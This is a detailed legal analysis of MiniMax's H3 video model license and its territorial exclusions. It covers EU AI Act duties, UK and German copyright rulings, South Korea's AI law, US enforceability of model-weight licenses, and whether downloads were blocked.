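H3 makes video from text, so it meets the first condition. MiniMax isn't known to have published how much computing it used to train H3, but a common rule of thumb gives a rough estimate by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (small pieces of training data) and then by six. With 33 billion parameters, H3 would cross the threshold at about 500 billion tokens. Video models often use tens of thousands of tokens for a five-second clip, so around 10 million clips would be enough. MiniMax trained its language model M3 on more than a million hours of video,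 equal to 720 million five-second clips. If it used even a small fraction of that for H3, the model is over the threshold.

A model that passes the test can still fall outside the category if it can do only a narrow task. The Commission's examples include models that only sharpen images, fill in missing parts of a picture, or generate music from a text prompt. H3 is harder to call narrow because it animates pictures, edits footage, and generates speech and sound. The Commission also considers text-to-video models flexible enough to handle many distinct tasks, so H3 is probably a general-purpose AI model, although the Commission would judge it individually.

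The music example may help explain MiniMax's other licenses. The company's Music 3 license apparently excludes no countries, and on the Commission's reading, the provider of a music generator has none of these duties. But M3 is plainly a general-purpose model and MiniMax offers it in the EU, so whether a model is general-purpose can't fully explain the differences between the licenses.

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. The provider of such a model must also test it for serious dangers, report incidents and protect it against theft. H3 would have needed about 50 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁵ operations. That is a lot for a video model, but outsiders can't rule it out without a figure from MiniMax.

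### The open-source exemption

The Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from some requirements. They don't have to write technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, and providers outside the EU don't need a representative there. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

H3's license fails the conditions in several ways. According to the European Commission, anyone interested must be able to get the model freely, and even a security check may not discriminate by country of origin. Limits that depend on the number of users and requirements to buy a separate commercial license also disqualify a model. MiniMax requires large businesses to get separate authorization, so H3 would fail even without the territorial term. M2, which has the MIT license, would probably qualify.

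The loss is modest, because even exempt providers must publish the training summary and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, the two duties that matter most to film studios. The Commission reasons that publishing weights reveals little about the data used to train them.

MiniMax links to the training summary for M3 in the *Terms & Policy* on its developer site but mentions none for H3. The company may believe that H3 isn't a general-purpose model or that the exclusion relieves it of the duty to publish a summary. It may also be late, as it was with M3.

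### What the downstream company would take on

If MiniMax offered no API in the EU and its exclusion held, the Toronto company would be the provider of H3 in Germany. It would have to document how H3 was trained and tested, adopt a copyright policy, appoint a representative in the EU and publish the training summary.

The Toronto company could not write that summary honestly. According to Paul, Weiss, the Commission asks developers to list the crawlers they used, the period in which they collected data, and the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, measured by amount of content. Smaller companies may list fewer domains. The Toronto company would have to get this information from MiniMax, which has no reason to help someone who is breaking its license.

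In practice, paragraph 59 deters companies more than it transfers duties. The Toronto company would risk the same fines as any other provider for not publishing information it has never seen. A well-advised company would stay out of Germany or use the API. If it went ahead anyway, European filmmakers who wanted to know whether H3 was trained on their work would learn nothing, because the duty to disclose would no longer fall on MiniMax, the only company that could tell them.

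The Commission asks much less of people who modify a model. Someone who fine-tunes H3 becomes a provider only if the change is significant, which usually means using more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Those who can't find or estimate the original amount may use a third of 10²³ operations as the threshold instead. For H3 that is about 170 billion tokens, or several million short clips, while a hobbyist teaching the model one cartoon character might use a few hundred clips. Anyone who exceeds the threshold has to document only the modification. The Toronto company gets no such relief under paragraph 59.

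A hobbyist who runs the unmodified weights in Berlin doesn't supply anything commercially, so she isn't a provider. If MiniMax's exclusion freed it from provider duties, nobody would have those duties for the copy on her computer.

### What applied in August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until a year later, according to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Models on the market before the duties began, such as Llama 4, have until August 2027 to comply.

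According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the EU's amendment to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026, just before the enforcement date, and postponed most rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and policing. It did not change the date for general-purpose models.

| Rule | Who has to comply | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation, copyright policy and training summary for general-purpose models | Model provider | 2 August 2025 |
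| Commission's power to investigate and fine model providers | – | 2 August 2026 |
| Disclosure of deepfakes | Whoever uses the AI system professionally | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | Provider of the AI system | 2 August 2026; 2 December for systems already on the market |
| Ban on systems for sexual images of real people without consent, or of children | System providers and users | 2 December 2026 |
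| Most rules for high-risk uses | System providers and users | December 2027 or August 2028 |

Since August the Commission has been able to demand information from MiniMax, test H3, and order MiniMax to reduce risks or recall the model. A recall would affect the API and the download page, but not the copies people already have.

The amendment also gives the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for systems whose maker developed the underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The AI Office, not 27 national regulators, would therefore oversee a video service that MiniMax runs on H3.

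Several rules in the table cover AI systems, meaning finished tools, so they apply to whoever builds or uses the tool. An app built on H3 that first went on sale in the EU in September had to mark its clips from the start, although MiniMax's license only encourages labels. If MiniMax's own service was on the EU market by 31 July, it had until 2 December to start marking clips.

Even an ordinary advertising agency can have a duty to disclose deepfakes. Under the Commission's July 2026 guidelines, deepfakes include realistic scenes that "could exist" even if the person or event never did, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). An agency in Berlin that uses the H3 API to invent a satisfied customer may have to tell viewers that the customer isn't real, unless they wouldn't take the clip for reality. The agency has the same duty whether it uses the API, a licensed copy or an unlicensed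 one.

The ban on sexual images comes closest to the worries about likenesses that MiniMax gives as a reason for the exclusion. It covers tools made to produce such images and general tools that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them, if their provider has not taken reasonable precautions. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) suggest cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its output. A developer of downloadable weights can do the first two but can't make users filter the output.

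Lawmakers allowed for this to some extent. The precautions must withstand attempts to get around them "without significant technical modification". If someone succeeds, what the provider must do depends partly on how it released the system, with open-source releases given as an example. A developer who fine-tunes H3 to remove its restraints and offers the result on a European website would therefore probably be responsible for that site. MiniMax would have a reasonable defense even without the exclusion, though the exclusion would strengthen it.

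The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models concern only the AI Act, so an exclusion that satisfied paragraph 59 would not settle a claim under copyright or privacy law.

### The United Kingdom and *Getty v Stability AI*

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act, so MiniMax has no provider status to avoid there. Copyright is a more concrete risk. In November 2025 the High Court in London ruled on how copyright applies to downloadable weights, in the photo agency Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the developer of the image model Stable Diffusion.

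Getty claimed that Stability had infringed its copyright by training the model on its photographs, but dropped the claim during the trial because it could not show that the training had taken place in the UK. The court therefore never ruled on it. The University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) concludes that developers can train abroad without being subject to UK copyright law.

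Getty's remaining argument was about the weights, which Stability had made available for download in the UK. Getty compared this to importing pirated goods. UK law forbids people from importing or commercially dealing in an infringing copy if they know or have reason to believe that it infringes. An object made abroad can count as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that training Stable Diffusion in the UK would have infringed copyright, so the weights were an infringing copy.

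The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that an intangible object, such as a file of weights, can be an "article" under this law. But she found that "the model weights are not themselves an infringing copy" (quoted in European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026), because they result from patterns the model learned and don't store the photographs. Copying photographs during training did not change this. Managing IP's *Mining the copyright aspects of Getty Images v Stability AI* says the immediate effect is that people can bring a model trained abroad into the UK without secondary infringement, provided its weights store no copies.

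Smith let Getty appeal because no court had considered the question before and the answer could affect software well beyond AI, as she explained in a passage quoted in Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*. The case reached the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. There was no sign of a judgment by early December.

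If the ruling stands, excluding the UK does little for MiniMax, at least against claims like Getty's. The exclusion becomes more useful if Getty wins. A London studio that downloaded H3 for its business would then be importing an infringing copy, and MiniMax could argue that the studio had done so without permission. The studio would have difficulty blaming the license, because the license excludes the UK.

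MiniMax would not be safe even then. Getty's complaint was that people in the UK could download Stable Diffusion, and they can download H3 too. MiniMax could also struggle to claim it had no reason to suspect a problem, since the Hollywood studios had complained to it in writing about an earlier video service.

### Germany and the GEMA cases

The Munich Regional Court took nearly the opposite view of what a model contains when it ruled against OpenAI in November 2025. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Germany, brought the case. ChatGPT could reproduce the lyrics of well-known German songs, and the court found that both the lyrics memorized in the model and those in its answers infringed copyright, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*. OpenAI has appealed, and the case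 could still go to the Court of Justice of the European Union, according to Conventus Law's *Germany landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court*.

The same court ruled against the music service Suno on 31 July 2026, the day MiniMax launched H3. GEMA had used fairly simple prompts to make Suno produce close imitations of six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". The judges compared the model to an MP3 or JPEG file, which discards some information but still holds a copy of the song or picture, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). They also found that Europe's exception for text and data mining does not cover memorized works, as Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* reports.

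The English and German rulings conflict less than they seem to. Smith found that the model in her case stored none of Getty's photographs. The Munich judges saw that a model could reproduce songs almost intact, and inferred that it contained them. A court could accept both approaches and check whether a simple prompt makes a given model reproduce the work. Nobody has published such tests for H3. It draws Nike's swoosh without being asked, which shows that it has learned some protected designs very well, but a logo is much simpler than a scene from a film.

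If H3 contains memorized works, a German studio that keeps the weights on its own server would be storing copies of those works. MiniMax's permission would not protect the studio, because MiniMax can't license Disney's films. The exclusion would help MiniMax argue that it never offered the weights in Germany and that the studio alone made the copies.

That argument would not cover the API, which MiniMax runs on its own servers. Suno also runs its models on its own servers. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* reports that the Munich court ordered Suno to stop storing the six songs in its model and to stop offering that model in Germany, with a penalty of up to €250,000 for each breach. The court also held Suno, not the person typing the prompt, responsible for the songs it generated. An adviser to the EU's highest court has likewise suggested that Google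 could be liable when its Gemini chatbot reproduces news articles, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*.

Suno's training in the United States didn't protect it either. The judges applied American copyright law to the training, rejected Suno's fair use defense, and ordered it to stop using the six songs. The ruling may have limited reach, because the court had authority over training abroad only under a rule for collecting societies like GEMA, according to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany*. Disney could not use that rule to sue MiniMax in Munich over training in China. But if a collecting society had a claim against MiniMax, a license that excluded Germany would not be a defense, because the claim would concern what MiniMax did before it released the model.

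### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or people in Korea, so a company without an office there can still be subject to it. The Act has no known counterpart to paragraph 59. MiniMax could argue that weights it refuses to license in Korea aren't meant to affect the Korean market, but the API is on sale there and does affect that market.

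The duties most relevant to H3 are about transparency. Companies that offer generative AI products or services must tell users that they are dealing with AI, label what it produces, and clearly disclose when realistic video is artificial. A company in Seoul that builds a video app on H3 has these duties itself, regardless of H3's license terms. The Act's safety duties start at 10²⁶ training operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk, so they almost certainly don't apply to H3.

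Foreign companies above a certain size also need a representative in Korea. One threshold is 1 trillion won (about $700 million) in yearly revenue, far more than MiniMax earns. Another is 10 billion won (about $7 million) from AI services, which MiniMax exceeds if sales outside Korea count.

The Act's maximum fine is small, at 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government announced when the Act took effect that it would not impose fines for at least a year. MiniMax therefore has little reason under the Act to close South Korea to H3, and even less because the Act applies to the API, which MiniMax kept open.

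### The United States

An exclusion can't help MiniMax against American claims about training, since any copying came before the license. Such claims depend on where the copying happened. When Smith rejected Getty's case, she added that Getty might still be able to sue "in the jurisdiction where the Model was in fact trained", according to SiliconANGLE (2025). In the Disney case, Nanonoble says that any copying for training took place in China. If the American court agrees, that could defeat the training claim regardless of the license.

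The exclusion also doesn't help with clips that MiniMax's own servers generate for American customers, the kind at issue in the Disney case. It is most useful for clips that Americans make on their own computers. Under the Cox decision, MiniMax's liability for those would depend largely on whether it had induced people to infringe. A license that forbids Americans to use H3 at all is some evidence that MiniMax didn't encourage them to infringe with it. That evidence isn't conclusive, since Hailuo's terms prohibited infringing prompts and the inducement claim still went ahead because of the advertising. An advertisement showing Americans how to make Spider-Man with the H3 weights would do MiniMax more harm than V.4 could offset.

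Copyright holders could also sue over the weights themselves. If an American court decided, as the Munich court did, that a model can contain copies of the works it memorized, distributing the model in the United States could mean distributing those copies. MiniMax would answer that it had not authorized distribution there. But it uploaded the files itself to a website run by an American company, and a court might consider that more important than the license.

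## Could MiniMax enforce the ban in court?

MiniMax would have trouble enforcing the ban against a company that simply downloaded H3 in an excluded country. It may own no copyright in the weights, and without copyright it would have to prove that the company had agreed to the license. It would have a much stronger case against people who clicked "accept" or signed an agreement.

No court is known to have decided such a claim, so this section uses a hypothetical one. MiniMax sues an advertising company in Ohio that downloaded H3 without asking permission and used it to make commercials for car dealers.

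MiniMax would first have to discover the banned use, because a downloaded model sends no data back to its developer. If a company rented H3 from a cloud provider, even that company might not know which license applied. Yuskeselieva (2026), in *Beyond the source code*, argues that cloud delivery leaves the obligations of open-model licenses in place but hides them from the businesses that end up using the models.

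Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that developers would lose many such cases. They argue that a developer that owns no rights in the weights has nothing to license, and that US copyright law may override any contract it relies on instead.

### Does MiniMax own a copyright in the weights?

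US copyright requires a human author, and H3's weights may not have one. MiniMax's engineers chose the training material, designed the network and set up the training, but a program calculated the 33 billion weights. The US Copyright Office compares a prompt for an AI-generated picture to "instructions to a commissioned artist", because the user describes the picture and the machine determines how it is drawn. Henderson and Lemley think that people who train a model have no more control over each weight than a prompter has over each brushstroke, and perhaps less.

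US copyright also doesn't cover processes or methods of operation, and the weights serve only to carry out a calculation. Even if a court accepted the engineers as authors, it could still find that the weights aren't copyrightable.

MiniMax's best analogy is to compiled software. Programmers write code that people can read, and a compiler turns it into ones and zeros. American courts have protected the ones and zeros since the 1980s, although hardly anyone can read them. H3's weights are also machine-made numbers, and the Ohio company copied all of them. But according to Henderson and Lemley, weights differ from compiled code because they aren't a translation of something a person wrote.

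MiniMax could also claim copyright in its selection of training clips, as the editor of an anthology can. But that copyright would cover the collection, which the Ohio company never had. If MiniMax argued that the weights contain the clips, Disney's lawyers would repeat that argument in their own case against MiniMax.

The Supreme Court declined on 2 March 2026 to reconsider whether copyright requires a human author, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026). The inventor Stephen Thaler had tried to register a picture with his AI system as its author. The case doesn't settle whether weights can be copyrighted, since MiniMax would name its engineers as the authors. In August 2026, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) still found "no settled precedent"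 on weights but considered copyright protection unlikely.

MiniMax's copyright claim is much safer for any code it wrote to run H3 than for the weights. That helps MiniMax very little, because the Ohio company can run the weights in ComfyUI, which other people wrote.

### Would Europe or Britain give a different answer?

If MiniMax sued over copying in Berlin or London, local copyright law would apply. Copyright in weights faces much the same objections under EU law as under American law. The EU's highest court has held that expression dictated by its technical function isn't original, which makes it difficult to claim copyright in weights.

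The EU also protects databases under a separate right that doesn't require creative authorship. The right covers a collection of independent items if the maker invested substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting them. For 15 years, the maker can stop others from extracting or reusing a substantial part of the collection. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* argues that weights could qualify, since the court has read "database" broadly enough to include a topographical map.

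The investment requirement is harder to meet. The court counts money spent on gathering existing material, not on creating new material, and training seems to create the weights. The article argues that training organizes information that was already in the data, but by that reasoning almost any calculation would count as gathering existing numbers. The argument wouldn't help a company in Shanghai or Singapore, such as MiniMax, anyway, because only makers based in the EU can have the right. A developer in Paris could try it against the Berlin studio.

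UK law is more favorable to MiniMax because it gives copyright to works "generated by a computer in circumstances such that there is no human author", as RPC's *UK Government's report on copyright and AI* explains. The author is whoever made the arrangements necessary to create the work, which for H3's weights would presumably be MiniMax. Automatic training would therefore not rule out copyright, but MiniMax would still have to show that a file of weights is an original work of a kind the law covers.

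The UK government would prefer to end this protection for wholly computer-generated works, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Until it does, the UK may be the excluded market where MiniMax has the best chance of owning a copyright in H3.

Hong Kong, whose law governs the license, has a similar rule. But Hong Kong copyright applies only in Hong Kong, so it would not cover copying in Ohio.

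### Did the Ohio company agree to anything?

Without copyright, MiniMax would have to sue for breach of contract. American courts usually hold people to terms they accepted with a click. They may also enforce terms that a user never clicked to accept, if the user had clear notice of them. Meta and Stability AI require a click before people can download certain models from their official pages, according to Henderson and Lemley.

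MiniMax's download page offers a few lines of code that fetch and start the model, with no step for accepting the license. A programmer could copy the code without opening the license.

In *Specht v. Netscape*, a federal appeals court in New York considered a similar download in 2002. Netscape offered a free program and mentioned its license below the download button, where users would see it only if they scrolled down. The court held that people who clicked the button had not agreed to the license.

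MiniMax could answer that a business is more likely than a casual visitor to know about the ban. The ban was in the news, and a company would normally check the license before installing a model of this size for paid work. Emails in which staff discussed the ban before downloading the model would be stronger evidence that the company knew the terms, though it could still argue that knowing them isn't the same as accepting them.

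The contract claim is much weaker if the company got H3 from someone else. For example, a repackaged copy of H3 on another server names and links to the license but doesn't reproduce it on the page. Henderson and Lemley note that people regularly re-upload models with the terms changed or missing. Copyright would cover those copies whether or not their users had read the license, but under contract law MiniMax might have a claim only against whoever passed the files on.

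The territorial term also makes a contract claim harder, because American and Hong Kong law generally require each side to give something in exchange. A studio in Singapore gets permission to use H3 in return for promising to follow the rules. The Ohio company gets no permission, so it could argue that MiniMax gave it nothing in return for a promise not to use the model. MiniMax would say that it supplied the files, and the company would reply that anyone could download them.

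Tencent would have an even harder time suing a Londoner for breaking its license agreement, because the agreement, by its own terms, doesn't apply there.

MiniMax gets good evidence of agreement from people in excluded markets who fill in its application form. But these applicants also get permission to use H3, reportedly automatically, so the Americans whom MiniMax could most easily hold to a contract are the ones it has exempted from the ban.

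### Is the ban a condition or a promise?

If MiniMax did own a copyright, it would want to sue for infringement, which offers stronger remedies than breach of contract. American courts allow this when someone breaks a condition that the license's permission depends on. Someone who only breaks a promise in the license still has permission and is liable only for breach of contract.

*Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) was about software for model trains. Robert Jacobsen's project gave its code away under a license that required users to credit its authors and describe any changes. Matthew Katzer's company used files from the project in a commercial product without doing so. The trial court treated these requirements as promises, but the appeals court held that they were conditions. Jacobsen could therefore sue for copyright infringement even though he had charged nothing for the code. Publishers of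 free software have relied on the case ever since.

Under *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), breaking a license term can support an infringement claim only if the breach involves one of the rights that copyright reserves to the owner. MDY sold a program that played the online game World of Warcraft while the player was away, which Blizzard's terms forbade. Blizzard argued that players who used it no longer had permission to load the game and were infringing its copyright. The court disagreed because using the program broke a promise but did not involve copying, changing or distributing the game in a way reserved to Blizzard.

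The ban on running H3 in Ohio would pass this test if copyright protected the weights. The company copied the weights when it downloaded them, and its computer copies them into memory each time it runs the model. MiniMax would hardly need *Jacobsen*, because its license never permitted use in the United States. The distinction matters more in Singapore, where a studio has a valid license and might break one of its rules.

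Even if MiniMax has a copyright, a court could refuse to enforce it because of a different clause in the license. Henderson and Lemley discuss *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990), in which a software company's license forbade customers to develop competing products for 99 years. The court called this a misuse of copyright and refused to enforce the copyright, even though the defendants had never agreed to that restriction. H3's license forbids using the model or its clips to improve any other AI model, so the Ohio company could raise the same defense even if it had never trained a model. Courts don't often accept this defense, and MiniMax's clause is less extreme than a 99-year ban on competing.

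### Could copyright law defeat the contract?

If the weights have no copyright, MiniMax might lose even if the Ohio company clicked "accept", because federal law overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright, a rule called preemption. A claim survives if it requires an extra element that makes it different in kind from copyright infringement, and courts disagree about whether agreeing to a contract counts as one.

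The best precedent for MiniMax is *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996). ProCD sold telephone listings on discs under a license that limited them to non-commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought the discs and sold access to the listings online. The telephone numbers could not be copyrighted, but the appeals court in Chicago enforced the license, reasoning that a contract, unlike copyright, restricts only the people who agree to it. H3's weights are also valuable data that copyright may not protect, released under a license that limits their use.

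Other courts have moved away from this view. The website Genius transcribed song lyrics it did not own, and its terms forbade copying the transcriptions. When the transcriptions appeared in Google's search results, Genius sued for breach of contract. A federal appeals court in New York ruled against it in 2022, holding that Genius was trying to control copying, which copyright law governs.

In *X v. Bright Data* (2024), the social network X sued a company for collecting and selling X users' public posts. Judge William Alsup in California found that X was using its terms to build "its own private copyright system". He was particularly concerned that X imposed those terms on hundreds of millions of people without negotiation.

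Ohio would be a bad place for MiniMax to make this argument. Its federal courts are in the Sixth Circuit, which Henderson and Lemley list among the courts that reject *ProCD*. That circuit has allowed contract claims based on a promise to pay for someone's idea, but H3's territorial term doesn't require the Ohio company to pay. It forbids the company to "reproduce, modify, distribute, or display" the model, and US law reserves nearly the same acts to copyright owners.

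"Use" is the one verb in the ban that doesn't closely match a copyright owner's rights, and MiniMax would probably base its case on that word. Henderson and Lemley expect terms against harmful uses, such as impersonating real people, to have a better chance than terms against competition, because they protect something other than control over copying. MiniMax could present its ban as a safety measure for countries with unsettled rules. But the ban covers every use in Ohio, including harmless ones such as making a tire commercial, so a court might not see it as a rule about harm.

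The choice of Hong Kong law could help MiniMax. The preemption statute overrides rights under U.S. state law, so MiniMax could argue that it doesn't apply to a contract governed by foreign law. An American judge might still refuse to let a standard-form contract avoid federal policy simply by choosing foreign law.

### What could MiniMax win, and where?

A court that found a breach of contract would normally try to put MiniMax in the position it would have been in if the other company had kept its promise. If that company would have used another model instead, MiniMax lost nothing. If it would have applied for permission, it might have received permission automatically and for free, so MiniMax may not have lost a fee.

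Lost API sales would be easier to count, but they could be small. At Atlas Cloud's August price, a thousand five-second clips cost $700, and only part of that would have gone to MiniMax.

The commercial licenses that Comfy has sold since late August give MiniMax a better argument. MiniMax could now show a court what customers pay for something close to what the Ohio company took without paying. This argument would not work against a hobbyist in Ohio, because Comfy sells no non-commercial license.

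A copyright claim would be worth more. MiniMax could seek statutory damages, as the studios are doing against it, without proving a loss. But these are usually available only if the owner registered the work before the infringement began or within three months of publication. To register H3, MiniMax would have to tell the Copyright Office which people wrote the model's weights.

MiniMax might care more about a court order to stop the unauthorized use. Before granting one, an American court would usually ask whether money would be an adequate remedy, and the company being sued could point out that MiniMax already sells permission through Comfy. MiniMax could answer that an unauthorized copy exposes it to further claims from film studios, but it would then be telling the court that its own model is likely to infringe.

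The license sends disputes to Hong Kong, and a court there could hear a case against an American company if it found that the company had agreed to this. But a company with no property in Hong Kong could ignore the case, and MiniMax would then have to ask an American court to recognize the judgment. American courts often enforce foreign judgments for money, but orders to stop doing something are much harder to enforce abroad. The company could also argue that the Hong Kong court had no authority over it because it had never accepted the license.

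Suing in Ohio from the start would avoid that detour, but Shanghai Xiyu might have to join the case if it owns the rights in the weights. Although Nanonoble grants the H3 license, normally only a copyright owner or someone with an exclusive license can sue for infringement. By joining, Shanghai Xiyu would be asking an American court for help while disputing, in the Disney case, that American courts have authority over it.

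Other federal laws would help MiniMax little. The main anti-hacking law covers unauthorized access to computers, but the Ohio company downloaded a file that MiniMax had published. The law against breaking digital locks doesn't fit because the file had no lock. MiniMax also can't claim the public weights as a trade secret. It could have a much stronger trade-secret claim over the undistilled weights, which it supplies only to Enterprise customers, if a customer leaked them despite a contract requiring secrecy.

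### Can MiniMax stop someone from showing a clip?

The ban on showing clips is even weaker, because MiniMax claims no rights over the clips in the license and probably couldn't claim any in the United States. According to Henderson and Lemley, if anyone is the author of a model's output, it is more likely the user than the developer. Showing a finished clip also doesn't copy the weights, so under the reasoning in *MDY* the ban would be only a contractual promise.

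The license can still bind a company that agreed to its terms. The Singapore studio with a client in Berlin is in some ways easier to sue than the Ohio company, because the studio received permission to use H3 in exchange for following the rules. If it claimed to have rejected the license, it would have trouble explaining why it used the model. A Hong Kong court would also have no reason to apply the American rule on preemption.

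Even if MiniMax won, damages would be negligible, because the studio could have made the same five-second clip through the API for about $0.70 and shown it in Berlin freely. A court might still order the studio to stop supplying such clips.

The client in Berlin promised MiniMax nothing, and MiniMax claims no rights in the video. The client can therefore show the commercial, and a television station can broadcast it, without owing MiniMax anything. The client might be liable if it knew about the ban and persuaded the studio to break it, but not if it had never heard of the license. The rule that studios and app makers must bind their own users doesn't change this much. Each customer's promise is made to the app maker, and if the app maker never obtained one, MiniMax would still have to sue the app maker.

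Nanonoble is already trying to enforce a related promise in its counterclaim against the Hollywood studios. The studios' investigators accepted Hailuo's terms when they signed in, so Nanonoble has better evidence of agreement than it would have against the Ohio company.

Preemption could still be a problem. Henderson and Lemley criticize a similar clause once used by the image service Midjourney, which threatened to collect money from users whose infringement of other people's rights cost it money. They think it would be odd for a developer to win a contract claim on that basis, and that the claim would be close to those that failed in the Genius and X cases. However, Nanonoble is relying on a promise to cover its losses, and courts have been more receptive to claims based on promises to pay. A ruling could show how a California court treats the company's standard terms, but not whether downloading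 a file counts as accepting a license.

### How good are the replies to Henderson and Lemley?

They concede, however, that some terms may be enforceable against users who actually agreed to them, especially in courts that follow *ProCD*. MiniMax could therefore strengthen its position by requiring users to log in and click to accept the license before each download. This would not bind people who got the files elsewhere, but it would remove the weakest part of a claim against a company that used the official page.

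Another reply is that training isn't entirely automatic. Engineers choose and clean the material, compare versions of the model, and train again if they dislike the results. Photographers also let a machine form the picture, and the Supreme Court accepted in 1884 that a photographer could be an author because of choices such as the pose and the lighting. The comparison has some force, but a photographer's choices are visible in the photograph, while nobody can tell which engineer's taste a particular weight in H3 expresses. The comparison also doesn't answer the objection that weights are functional.

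A more practical reply is that developers may not need copyright. In *Shadow Derivatives*, McCabe (2026) agrees that copyright's rules on derivative works don't cover weights, because weights are functional, but argues that companies have still gained exclusive control over what their models have learned.

A Chinese court has already protected model weights in another way. Douyin, the company behind the Chinese version of TikTok, had trained a model that turns people in photos and videos into cartoon characters. The rival app B612 then offered a very similar effect. The Beijing Intellectual Property Court compared the two models and found their structure and other internal data nearly identical, according to National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025). B612's operator, Yiruike, gave no evidence of substantial differences.

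On 31 March 2025 the court held that Yiruike had competed unfairly by using Douyin's model without permission. The court did not rely on copyright. Douyin had invested heavily in the model and gained a commercial advantage from it, which the court considered worth protecting.

MiniMax could try this argument against a competitor in China. It would be harder to use against the Ohio company, which makes car commercials, so it doesn't compete with MiniMax, and which took files that MiniMax had released to the public. American courts have also blocked unfair-competition claims that amount to complaints about copying. The Douyin case weakens the idea that nobody can protect weights, but it does little to help MiniMax enforce a territorial term in the United States.

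Henderson and Lemley also see the lack of lawsuits as a sign that developers doubt their own terms. That is plausible, and they add that a developer might avoid suing because a defeat could strengthen the precedents against it. But even with a valid license, a developer would rarely have good reason to sue a hobbyist. Some businesses also buy licenses because they don't want to be the test case, and those agreements don't appear in court records.

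### Has anyone enforced a license on weights?

No lawsuit or takedown up to December 2026 is known to have enforced a territorial term on model weights, and no court is known to have enforced any other kind of license on downloadable weights. The Douyin judgment is the closest, but it concerned a rival's copying, not license terms. Copyright suits against AI companies are common. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026) counted 139 in the United States by 31 August 2026.

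Meta has come closest to enforcing control over weights in the United States. In March 2023, after its first Llama model leaked, Meta sent takedown requests to websites where people were sharing the model without authorization. According to Henderson and Lemley, Meta gave up as copies spread and people began to contest the requests. Meta had meant the model for approved researchers, and the dispute had nothing to do with where anyone lived.

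MiniMax could send similar requests to an American host such as Hugging Face. The sender only has to assert in good faith that it has a copyright, without first proving it to a judge, and the host usually removes the file to protect itself from liability. But if the person who uploaded the file formally objects, the host can put it back after 10 to 14 business days unless MiniMax sues. If it sued, MiniMax would have to persuade a court that H3's weights have a human author.

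## Has the ban kept H3 out of the excluded markets?

The ban has not kept H3 out of the four excluded markets. American companies and researchers have worked openly with its weights since August 2026, some of them with MiniMax's permission. Nothing is known to have stopped anyone else in those markets from downloading the weights. The ban probably matters more to businesses that expect someone to check their licenses, but nobody has measured how many comply.

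### Did MiniMax block downloads?

Meta went further than MiniMax to keep its models out of the market it excluded. When Meta released Llama 3.2 in September 2024, the Hugging Face pages for the image-reading models had a barrier that read "Downloads of this model are not accessible from the European Union", according to Durner in *Multi-modal Llama EU availability*.

Accounts conflict on whether H3 downloads were blocked. A user in MiniMax's license thread wrote that nothing stopped people in the excluded countries from downloading the model. But on 4 August, the day after the release, CBINews' *由于版权问题，MiniMax H3被迫取消欧美地区开源* (2026) reported that some users could no longer download it normally.

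The user in the thread was almost certainly right. CBINews doesn't name a country, quote an error message, or say that MiniMax set up a block. According to its headline, copyright problems forced MiniMax to cancel the open release in Europe and America, but the license had excluded those markets from the moment the files appeared. The article ends by warning Americans that they are responsible for compliance if they download and use H3, which would make little sense if they couldn't download it.

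The download command in MiniMax's model card has no step for requesting access. Diffusers, a popular programming library, downloads the files automatically when a program requests H3. On the day of the Chinese report, Willison (2026), in *PipeNetwork/minimax-h3-mlx*, described using a similar command to download part of H3 from MiniMax's own page, and he mentioned no obstacle. He doesn't say where he was, so his experience doesn't prove that downloads worked from the United States.

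A failed download is weak evidence of a regional block without a message like the one on Meta's pages, and nobody is known to have seen one for H3. Some downloads may well have failed because a transfer of almost 200 gigabytes is easily interrupted, especially on release day. Some readers may also have mistaken the license's ban for a technical block.

MiniMax could probably have had such a block, at least for the EU, since Hugging Face had run one for Meta almost two years earlier. MiniMax has not explained why there wasn't one. A block covering the United States would have hindered the American developers who got H3 working in ComfyUI on release day.

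### What access controls can do once copies exist

A location check uses the network address of a download request to estimate which country it comes from. Meta's check was a poor match for its license, which depends on where people live. A German tourist in Tokyo could pass the check without having a license, while an American student in Rome would fail it despite having one. The Dublin employees of a Seattle company would also fail, although Meta's guidance lets them work with the models.

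A location check would suit H3 much better, because H3's license depends on where people use the model. But the check would happen only once, at download. A designer could download H3 in Zurich, where the license permits it, and then take her laptop to Munich without being checked again.

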